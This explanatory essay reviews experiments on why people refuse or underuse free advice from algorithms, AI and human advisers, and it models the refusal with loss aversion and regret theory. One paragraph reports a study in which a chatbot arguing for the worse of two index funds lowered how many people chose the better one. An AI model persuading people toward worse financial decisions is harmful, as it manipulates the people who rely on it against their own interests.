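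In a simulation, the average patient would spend $129 to $239 a year more on the plan she would choose than on the plan with the highest score, which would cost her $843. The range reflects different estimates of people's preferences. But a quarter of patients had almost nothing to gain, and some of the others may have had good reasons to pay more, such as trust in a particular insurer. A patient who received the letter couldn't know which group she was in.

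### Asking for help with moving dots

Laboratory studies avoid most of these problems, since people are already at the screen and know that the advice exists. In the dot-motion experiments in *Is it auto or manual?*, participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Without help, they were right about 95% of the time on the easier displays and 55% on the harder ones. In one experiment they could ask for a recommendation from an algorithm, which the experimenters set to be right either 70% or 80% of the time.

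Neither algorithm is worth consulting on an easy display, because people are more accurate than either one. On a hard display, the weaker algorithm raises a person's chance of being right by 15 percentage points and the better one by 25. Greater accuracy should therefore lead to more requests on the hard displays and make no difference on the easy ones. But people with the better algorithm asked for more recommendations on the easy displays. They may have been responding to a general impression that the algorithm was good. They may also have been testing it, since people can tell whether the algorithm is wrong only on an easy display.

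In other experiments with the same kind of task, Australian students knew that an algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard displays. They asked for its help on about 8% of the easy ones. On the hard ones, where students working alone did little better than chance, they asked 30% of the time if they had practised only on easy displays and 40% if they had practised on both. They therefore declined help on well over half of the displays where it would have improved their odds of being right.

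Students who asked for the recommendation had to wait a second for it to load. They earned about one Australian cent for each right answer, so a request that raised the chance of a right answer from 53% to 70% was worth less than a fifth of a cent, or roughly A$6.40 per hour of waiting. A student who didn't care to work for that rate had a reason not to ask, although asking would also have saved her the effort of staring at the dots.

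The experimenters also tested whether students had failed to work out the best strategy, by telling about half of a new group that using the algorithm on the hard displays would get them to 70%. These students asked for it on 56% of the hard displays, compared with 47% for students who weren't told, a difference small enough to be chance. Ignorance of the strategy can't explain why the informed students still went without help on the other 44%. The payment scheme might, because the bonus for hard displays required a good score in only two of the six rounds. Most students earned it, and further requests then brought them no money. Some students also said they wanted to compete against the algorithm.

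### Five points for a second opinion

Economists have a theory that experts tell clients what they already believe to seem competent and keep the clients' business. The theory assumes that clients trust an adviser more after hearing their own opinion repeated, and then want more advice. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested this assumption on 307 people in Toulouse.

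Participants guessed the colour of a ball that a computer had drawn from a jar of ten. They knew that six balls were green and four blue, or seven and three in another version. A computerised adviser, which they saw as a robot, recommended a colour. It was equally likely to be "perfect" (always right) or "defective" (right half the time), so its overall accuracy was 75%. The first recommendation was free and appeared automatically. Participants then guessed the colour of a second ball, and could buy another recommendation from the same robot for 5 points. A right guess earned 500 points, or €5.

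This advice was not strictly free, but the price was only 1% of the prize. It was usually a bargain too. Suppose that six balls are green and the first recommendation is green. A perfect robot recommends green 60% of the time and a defective one 50%, so the chance that this robot is perfect rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. Its next recommendation will then be right about 77% of the time. A participant who guesses green without help is right 60% of the time, and 17 extra points of probability on a 500-point prize are worth 86 points. The same calculation gives the other cases:

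| Green balls in the jar | First recommendation | Chance that the robot is perfect | Accuracy of its next recommendation | Value of that recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | green | 55% | 77% | 86 points |
| 6 of 10 | blue | 44% | 72% | 61 points |
| 7 of 10 | green | 58% | 79% | 46 points |
| 7 of 10 | blue | 38% | 69% | nothing |

With six green balls, participants should always have bought the recommendation, but they did so only 55% of the time. With seven, they bought it 49% of the time. The rates were lower, at 47% and 40%, among a separate group whom the experimenters first asked how likely the robot was to be perfect. Bregolin and colleagues suggest that the question drew attention to the possibility that the robot was defective.

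Hearing a recommendation that matched the more likely colour did not make people buy more. It also did not change most people's opinion of the robot, and about half of those who gave their opinion never revised it. People who thought more highly of their robot were no more likely to buy from it.

Participants seem to have acted out of habit. Across the versions with one robot, between 13% and 21% of participants never bought a recommendation in any of the 15 rounds, while others always bought one. The rest tended to repeat their previous choice if their guess had been right, which is a useless rule here because each round brought a new robot. In the last five rounds participants named their own price, and those who wanted advice bid far more than 5 points on average. The refusals therefore don't reflect a general view that the advice was worth about 5 points and not quite worth buying.

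Low stakes may have encouraged people to rely on habit. Only one of the 15 rounds counted for payment, so with six green balls, refusing the advice reduced a participant's expected payment by about four or five cents. Many also did not fully understand the rules, as participants answered about 70% of the comprehension questions correctly on average.

### Paying for a better algorithm

People may decline advice because they can't tell good advice from bad. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) had 298 people choose lotteries from lists, much as shoppers choose products from search results. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how well they suited the person's taste for risk, which Schleef had measured beforehand. The other gave weight to the platform's interest in paying out less. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds, knowing them only as "Algorithm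 1" and "Algorithm 2". The lotteries they chose when the ranking was based on their taste for risk were worth $0.72 more on average.

Participants then received a dollar and a slider that set their chance of getting each algorithm for the last ten rounds. Leaving the slider at 50% was free, and each point in either direction cost two cents. Of the 298 participants, 150 paid to raise their chance of getting the better algorithm, 88 paid to raise their chance of getting the worse one, and 60 paid nothing. On average, people paid only $0.15 more for each extra dollar that the better algorithm would earn them, and Schleef concludes that they underestimated its benefit.

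The 15 cents is a smaller shortfall than it seems, because an extra dollar of gain justifies paying only 50 cents more. A person who left the slider at 50% already had an even chance of getting the better algorithm, so moving it to 100% secured only half of the gain. The price was also high, at two cents a point. Moving the slider paid off only for someone who gained more than $2 from the better algorithm, and the average gain was $0.72. Someone with the average gain who cared only about money should have left the slider alone. The best evidence of confusion is the 88 people who spent money to get the worse ranking after trying both.

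Everyone had to use one of the two algorithms, so this experiment does not measure how often people refuse advice. But nearly a third of participants misjudged the algorithms after ten rounds with each, so it is not surprising that others misjudge an algorithm they have never tried.

### How much of this is inertia or ignorance?

Inertia and ignorance could account for nearly all of the refusal in the insurance trial. Only about 10% of Part D members nationally switch plans in a given year, so most people who got the letter were probably not making a decision the tool could have helped with. Others may not have opened the letter or may have had the wrong kind of plan. Refusal fell from 96% to 20% after enrolment, which fits this explanation, although the people who enrolled were also keener than the rest. The refusal rate in the film quiz was similar, at about a quarter.

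The brokerage customers' behavior is harder to explain this way. They traded actively, and the brokerage phoned those who ignored its e-mail, so many of them must have known about the offer. They did not know that the advice was unbiased or how poor their own portfolios were, but a bank can't fix that kind of ignorance by announcing that its advice is good. Distrust of the broker or a dislike of being told how to invest would also produce the same 5%.

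Laboratory participants knew that the advice existed and how accurate it was, at least in the dot-motion and Toulouse experiments. Even so, much of their refusal seems to come from habit, small stakes or a poor grasp of what the advice was worth, because refusals varied from round to round in ways that had little to do with the advice. The people most likely to dislike advice itself are the 13% to 21% in Toulouse who never bought any, but even they saved 5 points each time they refused.

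## Is it the algorithm that people avoid, or advice in general?

The refusal rates from the brokerage, the insurance trial and Toulouse can't show whether people were avoiding the algorithm or advice in general, because none of those studies offered the same advice from a person. Other researchers have compared the two sources directly. Their results seem to conflict because they used different alternatives to the algorithm and measured different things.

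### The admissions experiment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than human judges did. In 2000, a review of 136 studies found an average advantage of about 10%. Yet people often still preferred human judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people forgive humans more easily than machines. A driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off, but if her satnav made the same mistake, she might stop using it.

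They ran five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. They saw facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates on a measure of grades, reputation and career success. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same facts.

In an unpaid first stage, one group forecast the percentiles of 15 students and learned the true result after each forecast. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third made their own forecasts and saw the model's next to them. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, with $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

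Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But $1.78 also means that the model's forecasts were close enough to earn money fewer than two times in ten, so anyone who watched it for 15 rounds saw it miss repeatedly.

People who had watched the model forecast were much less likely to choose it. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points between those who had seen both the model and the human forecaster and those who had not seen the model. Seeing their own mistakes did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

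Two of the other experiments asked participants to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the larger experiment, with 1,036 people, the gap works out to only about 15 points. Accuracy may have mattered after all, although the task and the participants were also different.

In that experiment, the control group, who had seen no forecasts, expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to manage 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had watched both forecasters expected 16 and 9. They had good reason to think less of the model than the control group did, but they underestimated its lead. They put their own typical error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right, but put the model's at 6.5 when it had been 4.4.

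Many people bet on their own forecasts even though they thought the model was better. Among participants who rated the model as more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 45% of those who had watched it make forecasts chose their own, as did 37% of those who had not.

All of this concerns delegation, and the same team later found that resistance declines when people keep some control over the final decision.

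### One piece of advice, two labels

Logg and colleagues noticed that participants in the 2015 paper who had not yet seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent. The paper had shown that people turn away from an algorithm after watching it err, but many researchers were citing it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

In their own label experiments, Logg and colleagues typically used the average of earlier participants' guesses as the advice, which they could truthfully describe as coming from other people or from an algorithm. Participants gave the advice more weight under the algorithm label in the photograph task, and they did the same with more personal subjects. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the advice a weight of 0.37 under the algorithm label and 0.21 under the human one. When 286 people guessed how attractive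 and funny a stranger would find a potential date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26.

The result differed from what researchers expected. Logg and colleagues showed the dating materials to 119 researchers, most of them recruited through the mailing list of the main society for the study of judgment. On average, they predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 *more* weight than the algorithm's. More accurate predictions gave them a better chance of winning a $100 prize.

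Logg and colleagues also let 52 students choose between seeing another participant's estimate and an algorithm's, and 39 chose the algorithm. Because the students chose which advice to consult, this experiment is closer to the subject of free advice than the label experiments are.

When people could stake their bonus on either the algorithm or another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own estimate. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but they had more confidence in themselves (2.86) than in another participant (2.53). The 22-point gap seems to come from people's regard for their own judgment, which would probably have led some of them to turn down a very good human adviser too.

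The other group was professionals, 70 people who worked in American national security. Logg and colleagues asked them and 301 online participants four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the online participants'. That comparison is based on only three questions, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong, so the evidence that experts discount advice is stronger than the evidence that doing so makes their forecasts less accurate.

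### When the rival is a professional

In nearly all of those experiments, the human adviser was an amateur or a crowd of amateurs. Later studies have compared algorithms with professionals, often on financial questions. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, ran three paid experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or from a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when Merkle let participants choose an adviser, most chose the professional.

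Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see what it recommends. People have to decide whether to consult free advice before they can read it, so someone could turn down advice that she would have followed if she had seen it. But the people who picked the professional wanted advice and were choosing between two sources of it, so we can learn little from their choice about what they would have done if the alternative to ChatGPT had been no advice.

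Experiments with over 1,250 people at City St George's, University of London, reported in November 2026, found a similar split. Participants preferred advice from humans, but human and AI advice influenced their decisions equally. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), concluded that hating neural networks does not stop them from affecting your finances. Musso and Kappes (2023), at the same university, had already measured both preference and influence. They asked 716 people which kind of adviser they preferred, and had them play an investment game for money over 26 or 32 rounds with advice from one kind or the other.

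Himmelstein and Budescu measured both whether forecasters preferred human or algorithmic advice and how far the advice changed their forecasts. Their preferences did not predict the size of the change. A survey question about trust in AI is therefore a poor guide to how much people will follow its recommendations.

Machines can even be the more persuasive source. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better whatever the investor wanted. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers, who had a financial incentive, also steered people, but significantly less. The chatbot and the humans wrote their own arguments, so the chatbot may have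 persuaded more people because it argued better rather than because they preferred advice from a machine. Still, the results rule out the idea that people discount whatever a machine tells them.

Other results suggest that people avoid the algorithm in particular. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 Americans saw forecasts of the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, from AI or from both together, and preferred the human expertise. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment in which savings bank customers were more likely to follow investment advice from a human adviser working with an AI than from the AI alone, especially when the investment was risky. Since the only difference was whether a person was involved, these customers were not refusing advice in general.

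The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. The meta-analysis separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and finds a strong advantage for human advice when people have to decide. This suggests that the dislike of AI affects people's decisions as well as their stated opinions.

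Part of the conflict may come from the subject of the advice. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* covers two studies on health and finance. People preferred human experts in both fields, and more strongly in health. They were equally willing to follow AI in both, but in health they had more confidence in the human expert and were more likely to follow her advice. So some of what looks like aversion to the algorithm is respect for doctors. The second study also used hypothetical decisions, so participants had nothing at stake.

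### Beliefs or distaste?

A person who prefers a doctor to a program may think the doctor is right more often, or she may dislike taking advice from a program however good it is. The first reason is consistent with the theorem on free information as long as her beliefs are sensible. The second would be a real aversion to algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapts a model of gender discrimination to tell the two reasons apart.

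In the model, someone judges a piece of work after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it. Her aversion is the difference between how well she receives the same work under the two labels:

$$\text{aversion} = \frac{\tau_q}{\tau_q+\tau_\eta}\,(\hat\mu_H-\hat\mu_A)+(c_A-c_H)$$

Here μ̂<sub>H</sub> and μ̂<sub>A</sub> are her beliefs about the average ability of humans and algorithms, and c<sub>H</sub> and c<sub>A</sub> are her discomfort at approving the work of each. The fraction depends on how precise her expectations about quality are before she sees the work (τ<sub>q</sub>) and how clearly the work reveals its quality (τ<sub>η</sub>).

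Suppose she expects humans to be 10 points better on some scale and has no distaste for either. If the work is as informative as her expectations, the fraction is one half and she marks the algorithm down by 5 points. If the work is nine times as informative, the fraction is one tenth and she marks the algorithm down by 1 point. Prejudice about ability therefore fades as the evidence gets clearer, but distaste doesn't, because the second term has no fraction in front of it. An aversion that is just as strong on clear-cut questions as on vague ones must be distaste.

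Antoniou tested this with 349 people in Britain, who judged whether five answers to economics questions were right and earned 50p for each correct verdict. Some people had questions with a definite mathematical answer, and others had questions that called for judgment. Antoniou told some participants that economists had written the answers, told others that AI chatbots had, and gave the rest no source, but the answers were the same whatever the stated source.

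She expected the chatbots to do worse on the questions that called for judgment, but they did not. There was no sign of aversion on the definite questions either, so the experiment couldn't separate beliefs from distaste as explanations for aversion.

The null result is also less firm than it sounds. Fewer than 70 people saw each label for each kind of question. For the definite questions, Antoniou tested whether the two groups were equivalent, but she counted them as equivalent if they differed by less than 1.5 "net votes" (answers judged right minus answers judged wrong). Changing one verdict moves that score by 2, so the test could miss a moderate prejudice of up to three-quarters of an answer out of five, or 15 percentage points.

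### What would people pay?

Asking people to bid for advice gives a finer measure than asking which source they prefer. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (2026), Hanaki, Mao and colleagues did this with 311 students in Osaka. Each student saw ten charts of a share's price over 12 months and forecast its price 30 days later. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and students lost one point for each percentage point of error.

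The students then stated the most they would pay per chart, from 0 to 10 points, to see someone else's forecast before forecasting again. A computer drew a random price for each chart, and students who had bid at least that much paid that price and saw the advice. Under this rule, students can't gain by bidding more or less than the advice is worth to them.

Each student could bid for only one source. One group bid for the forecasts of a machine-learning algorithm trained on share prices. Another bid for the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and a third for the average forecast of 233 students like themselves.

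| Source | Average bid | Share who bid nothing | Average weight given to the advice | Highest bid that would have avoided a loss on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 points | 6% | about 0.8 | 0 points |
| Analysts | 4.21 points | 8% | about 0.8 | 1.94 points |
| Students | 3.02 points | 20% | 0.57 | 1.11 points |

Hanaki and colleagues had predicted, from the literature on algorithm aversion, that the analysts' advice would attract the highest bids. The algorithm's advice attracted slightly higher bids, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The students who bought the algorithm's advice relied on it heavily and lost about 3 points per chart on average, because its forecasts were the worst of the three.

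The zero bids are the closest thing here to a refusal of free advice, since the lowest possible price was a tenth of a point, worth 0.6 yen. A fifth of the students bid zero for advice from their peers, but only 6% did so for advice from the algorithm. People who think share prices are unpredictable have no reason to buy a forecast from anyone, and those 6% turned out to be right to bid nothing, because the algorithm's advice in this experiment wasn't worth even a small price.

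The students kept overpaying after seeing their results. They bid again and ranked the three sources in the same order. In a second experiment, the researchers gave more frequent and more detailed feedback, including how much each person had gained from the advice after its cost. People adjusted their bids mainly in response to improvements in accuracy and kept overpaying, especially for the algorithm.

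### Going halfway

People partly refuse free advice when they move only part of the way towards it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 South Korean employees who manage their own workplace pension investments. Participants divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on the portfolio's performance. They then saw a portfolio from an AI system and could revise their own.

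Participants were randomly given a recommendation for either an aggressive portfolio or a cautious one. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in their final choices. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved toward the recommendation, covering about half the distance. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

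Choi and colleagues did not compare the AI with a human adviser, so the 37% figure does not show that people distrust AI in particular. People treat human advice in much the same way. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate. The measures differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the Korean employees held back because the adviser was an AI. Some had a reason to hold back whoever the adviser was, since the right pension portfolio depends on how much risk a person wants.

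Some of the resistance came from people overrating their own work. Participants who wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better than the recommended one in every respect revised as much as the others did, but less of their revision went towards the AI's advice. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some people may have been justifying what they had just done.

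### What is left for the algorithm to explain

Only one set of experiments directly compares machines and people on the decision to remain ignorant. In *The Brain-Attic*, Han and Dietvorst varied whether information would come from a machine or a human, and what it was about. They thought people worried about privacy or embarrassment might avoid information less if it came from a machine, since nobody would watch them hear it, and that people worried about accuracy might be more willing to hear it from a human. Across five experiments, they found no significant difference.

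Dietvorst co-wrote the 2015 paper, so this null result did not come from someone with a stake in showing that algorithm aversion is a myth. But the published abstract gives no sample sizes, so we can't tell from it whether the experiments could have detected a modest difference. Opposite effects could also have cancelled out, for example if embarrassment pushed people towards the machine as much as doubts about accuracy pushed them towards the human.

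Together with the Osaka bids and the 39 of 52 students who asked to see an algorithm's estimate, this leaves little sign that people refuse to *look* at advice because a machine produced it. The customers who turned down the German brokerage's portfolio advice would probably have turned down most of the same advice from a stranger on the phone. The clearest exceptions arise when people can get advice from a trusted professional instead, and describing the stakes as losses can remove even their preference for the professional.

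People's reactions to mistakes are the stronger reason to think they treat algorithms differently from other advisers. In the 2015 experiments, seeing the model err lowered confidence in it every time, while seeing people err lowered confidence in them in only one of the four experiments that tested it. Merkle's participants also lost some enthusiasm for ChatGPT once they could see how their investments were doing partway through, because the outcomes drew attention away from the quality of the recommendations. Anyone who uses a free tool regularly will see it fail, so mistakes could matter more outside the laboratory than in experiments that reveal no results. But the Osaka students kept bidding for a poor algorithm after watching it cost them money, so errors do not always put people off. One possible reason is that a wrong share price forecast is unsurprising, whereas people in 2015 had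 expected the model to be right most of the time.

In another sign of distaste, Dietvorst and colleagues found that when people were equally confident in the model's forecasts and a human's, most bet on the human, particularly if they had watched the model make forecasts. Judging by their stated confidence, they expected to lose nothing by this choice. Watching the model also made people less likely to choose it, by more than their stated confidence could explain, either because a five-point scale is too crude to capture what they thought of it or because they had come to dislike using it.

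## How can following a recommendation feel like a loss?

In the 2015 forecasting experiments, many people bet on their own forecasts even though they said the model was more likely to be exactly right. Someone who cared only about the bonus would have bet on the model. Perhaps they expected to feel worse about a mistake made on the model's advice than about one of their own.

Economists often explain such feelings with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a *reference point*, often what they already have. They also show *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. The relative weight of losses is written λ, so when λ is 2, losing £10 feels as bad as winning £20 feels good.

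Imas, Sadoff and Samek (2017), in *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?*, estimated λ for 134 people at Carnegie Mellon University, partly by offering them coin tosses that won $5 on one side and lost between $1 and $10 on the other. The median was 1.59. Someone with the median results would turn down the toss if they could lose more than about $3. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, dispute that losses outweigh gains as a general rule and argue that this depends on the context.

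Prospect theory also doesn't specify the reference point. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), a comparison of models of risky choice, tries six rules for setting the reference point on each person's choices between gambles and keeps the one that fits best. For someone who gets advice, the two obvious candidates are her own first answer and the recommendation, and they lead to opposite predictions.

### If the reference point is her own answer

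In the earlier two-answer question, the prize is £10, she is 60% sure of A, and the algorithm is right 80% of the time. In 100 such questions, the algorithm recommends B on 44, and B is right on 32 of those.

Suppose she already thinks of A as hers. If she switches to B and A turns out to be right, she has given up £10 that she would have won. Let *L* be how much this hurts, in pounds, on top of missing the prize. Such a loss happens on 12 questions in 100, so following the advice is worth 8 − 0.12*L* to her. Sticking with A is worth £6. She will therefore reject the advice if *L* is more than about £16.70.

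The size of *L* depends on how loss-averse she is. If a lost £10 counts λ times as much as a gained £10, then *L* = 10(λ − 1), and *L* passes £16.70 when λ passes 2.67. This threshold is 32/12, the ratio of B's probability to A's once she has seen the recommendation. In general, a person like this changes her answer only if the recommended answer is more than λ times as likely to be right as her own.

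Ordinary loss aversion is too weak to make her reject this algorithm. With the median λ of 1.59, *L* is £5.90, and with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25 it is £12.50. But if the algorithm were right only 70% of the time, B would be 1.56 times as likely as A after it recommended B. Somebody with the median λ would stick with A and earn £1 less per question on average. So this account mainly predicts that people will reject advice that is a little better than their own judgment.

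This explanation also fits the pension experiment, in which most employees moved only part of the way towards the AI's recommendation, but reasonable trust in their own choices would produce the same pattern. Choi and colleagues also found that people revised more than others if their first portfolios were less efficient than the AI's, yet did not end up significantly closer to its recommendation. Attachment to a first choice does not obviously explain this result.

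Rejecting advice because following it feels like a loss is also easy to confuse with rejecting it out of distrust. In the pricing experiment, many participants stopped following the algorithm when a competitor undercut them, which *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* attributes to lost trust. Someone who no longer believes the advice can reject it even if *L* is zero.

### If the reference point is the recommendation

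In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess assume instead that the recommendation sets the reference point. After an algorithm makes a recommendation *R*, their decision-maker chooses an action *A*, which is either safe or risky. The state of the world *Y* is either good or bad. For example, a doctor can order a test (safe) or skip it (risky) for a patient who is either healthy (good) or ill (bad).

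An unnecessary test costs *c*<sub>I</sub> and a missed illness costs *c*<sub>II</sub>. These ordinary costs make up the loss ℓ(*Y*, *A*), which is zero when the doctor gets it right. The doctor also feels an extra loss if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong:

$$\ell^*(Y,A,R)=\ell(Y,A)+\begin{cases}\Delta_I & \text{if } Y=\text{good},\ A=\text{safe},\ R=\text{risky}\\ \Delta_{II} & \text{if } Y=\text{bad},\ A=\text{risky},\ R=\text{safe}\end{cases}$$

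Without the extra losses, she should order the test whenever the probability of illness is above *c*<sub>I</sub>/(*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>). With them, the threshold depends on the recommendation:

$$p^{R}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_{II}} & \text{if the algorithm recommends the test}\\[2ex] \dfrac{c_I+\Delta_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_I} & \text{if it recommends skipping the test}\end{cases}$$

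McLaughlin and Spiess derive the extra losses from prospect theory. If the doctor compares each outcome with what she would have got by following the recommendation, and losses count λ times as much as gains, then Δ<sub>I</sub> = (λ − 1)*c*<sub>I</sub> and Δ<sub>II</sub> = (λ − 1)*c*<sub>II</sub>.

Suppose an unnecessary test costs 1, a missed illness costs 9 and λ is 2. Without the extra losses, the doctor tests anyone whose chance of being ill is above 10%. If the algorithm recommends the test, the threshold drops to 1/19, or about 5%. If it recommends skipping the test, the threshold rises to 2/11, or about 18%. These thresholds apply to her estimate after she has accounted for the information in the recommendation. So she will test a patient she thinks has a 7% chance of being ill if the algorithm recommends testing, and skip the test for one she thinks has a 15% chance if it recommends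 skipping.

The model therefore predicts that people follow recommendations too often. As the extra losses grow, people comply more often, and their decisions get worse because they make less use of what only they know. The effect is largest in doubtful cases and disappears when the doctor is certain of the right answer, because she then runs no risk of being wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess propose designing the algorithm to give the recommendation that people are most afraid to overrule less frequently, and to make no recommendation at all when its prediction is uncertain.

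The two-answer question shows the same effect. Let *M* be the felt loss of having ignored good advice. For the person who is 60% sure of A, always sticking with A is worth only £6 − 0.32*M* on average, so she has one more reason to switch when the algorithm recommends B, and switching is the right choice. For someone who is 90% sure of A, the algorithm recommends B on 26 questions in 100, and A is still right on 18 of them. She can expect £9 − 0.08*M* if she always sticks with A, and £8 if she always follows the algorithm. When *M* is above £12.50, she follows the algorithm and wins 80 times in 100, although she would have won 90 times without any advice.

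McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a cost that applies to every departure from the recommendation, whether or not it proves to be a mistake. Someone who faces this cost might follow a recommendation that she knows is wrong. They think this cost better describes cases where an organisation penalises departures than cases where people fear only their own feelings.

The reference point may depend on which answer comes first, the algorithm's or the person's own. McLaughlin and Spiess cite studies in which people stayed closer to an algorithm's recommendation when they saw it at the start than when they first made a provisional judgment. Perhaps moving away from the first answer feels like a loss. The order could also matter without any feeling of loss, because people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

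### Refusing to look

A person can have both feelings at once. If the 60% person looks at the advice, she can then choose whichever is better for her, following it or ignoring it, so looking is worth

$$\max(8-0.12L,\; 6-0.32M)$$

to her, compared with £6 if she doesn't look.

If ignoring good advice doesn't hurt, *M* is zero and the second term is £6. Looking then can't leave her worse off, however large *L* is, because she can read "B", decide that she couldn't bear to drop A, and answer A as she would have anyway. The fear of losing a right answer therefore explains why she would reject the advice, but not why she would avoid seeing it.

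She refuses to look only if *L* is above £16.70 and *M* is above zero. If *L* is £20 and *M* is £1, following is worth £5.60 and ignoring is worth £5.68, so she would pay up to 32p to avoid seeing the recommendation. If *M* is £5 instead, ignoring is worth only £4.40, and she would pay up to 40p. But if the recommendation appeared anyway, she would follow it, because £5.60 is more than £4.40. An experimenter would therefore class her as a willing user if the advice was shown to her automatically, but as a refuser if she could choose whether to see it.

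The table shows what each feeling predicts when the algorithm is right 80% of the time.

| What hurts | 60% sure of A, sees B | 90% sure of A, sees B | Who refuses to look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only dropping a right answer (*L*) | Sticks with A if *L* is above £16.70 | Sticks with A | Nobody |
| Only ignoring good advice (*M*) | Switches to B | Switches to B if *M* is above £12.50 | The 90% person |
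| Both | Sticks with A if *L* is above £16.70 + 2.67*M* | Switches to B if *M* is above £12.50 + 2.25*L* | The 90% person, and the 60% person if *L* is above £16.70 |

The 90% person has nothing to gain from the algorithm, so any discomfort about ignoring it is enough to make her decline it. She loses no money by declining. For someone to decline at a financial loss, both feelings have to be present and *L* has to be large.

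The calculation also assumes that not looking is painless. If she answers A and loses, she may reflect that a free recommendation was available and would probably have been right, since it would have been B on 32 of the 40 questions she got wrong. If leaving good advice unread hurt as much as ignoring it, refusing would be worth 6 − 0.32*M*, the same as looking and then ignoring the advice. Refusing makes sense only if leaving the advice unread hurts less, for instance because she never finds out what the algorithm would have recommended.

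### Regret and lottery tickets

Regret theory, which several economists developed in the early 1980s, describes these feelings without specifying a reference point. In this theory, people compare what they got with what they would have got from the option they turned down, and choose partly to avoid a painful comparison. *L* is then the regret of switching wrongly, and *M* is the regret of staying wrongly.

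If regret over switching and regret over staying hurt equally, regret makes the 60% person more likely to follow a recommendation of B, because she would regret switching 12 times in 100 and staying 32 times. Regret can explain why she would stick with A only if regret over switching hurts more. Kahneman and Tversky found some support for this in 1982. They described two investors who each ended up $1,200 worse off, one because he moved from a better stock to a worse one and the other because he decided not to move from the worse stock to the better one. Almost everyone thought the investor who had moved would feel more regret.

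Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, tested whether people will give up a reward to avoid such feelings. They gave 61 engineering students tickets in a draw for a 50-shekel book voucher and offered an expensive chocolate truffle to anyone who would swap tickets with a classmate. Only 25 agreed, although 49 wrote that every ticket had the same chance of winning. When the experimenters gave other students pens and offered to exchange each one for an identical pen plus one shekel, over 90% swapped.

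In another experiment, the students' tickets carried numbers, and a throw of the dice decided the winner. Of the 32 students offered a replacement ticket with a different number, 17 swapped, compared with 28 of the 29 offered one with the same number. So the students were attached to their original chance of winning rather than the paper, much as a person might be attached to answer A.

Bar-Hillel and Neter found no consistent increase in swapping when students would never learn whether their old ticket had won, though they had expected one. Even when the experimenters took the old tickets out of the draw, only 43% of the students swapped. Bar-Hillel and Neter conclude that students feared regretting the swap itself if they then lost. One student wrote that if she kept her ticket and lost, she would know that she "wouldn't necessarily have won" by swapping.

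The case for regret rests largely on ruling out other explanations. When the experimenters asked a later group directly, 43% saw no possibility of feeling regret, and participants' answers did not predict who would swap.

We also learn only a little about the size of *L* from these experiments. With an 80-shekel prize and a class of 40, a student who swaps has a 1 in 40 chance of giving away the winning ticket. If she turns down a one-shekel bonus because of that chance alone, she must value the regret at more than 40 shekels, or half the prize. The 60% person has to value the regret at 1.67 times the prize before she would reject an 80% algorithm. Some of the students may have felt regret that strongly, but their choices don't show that they did.

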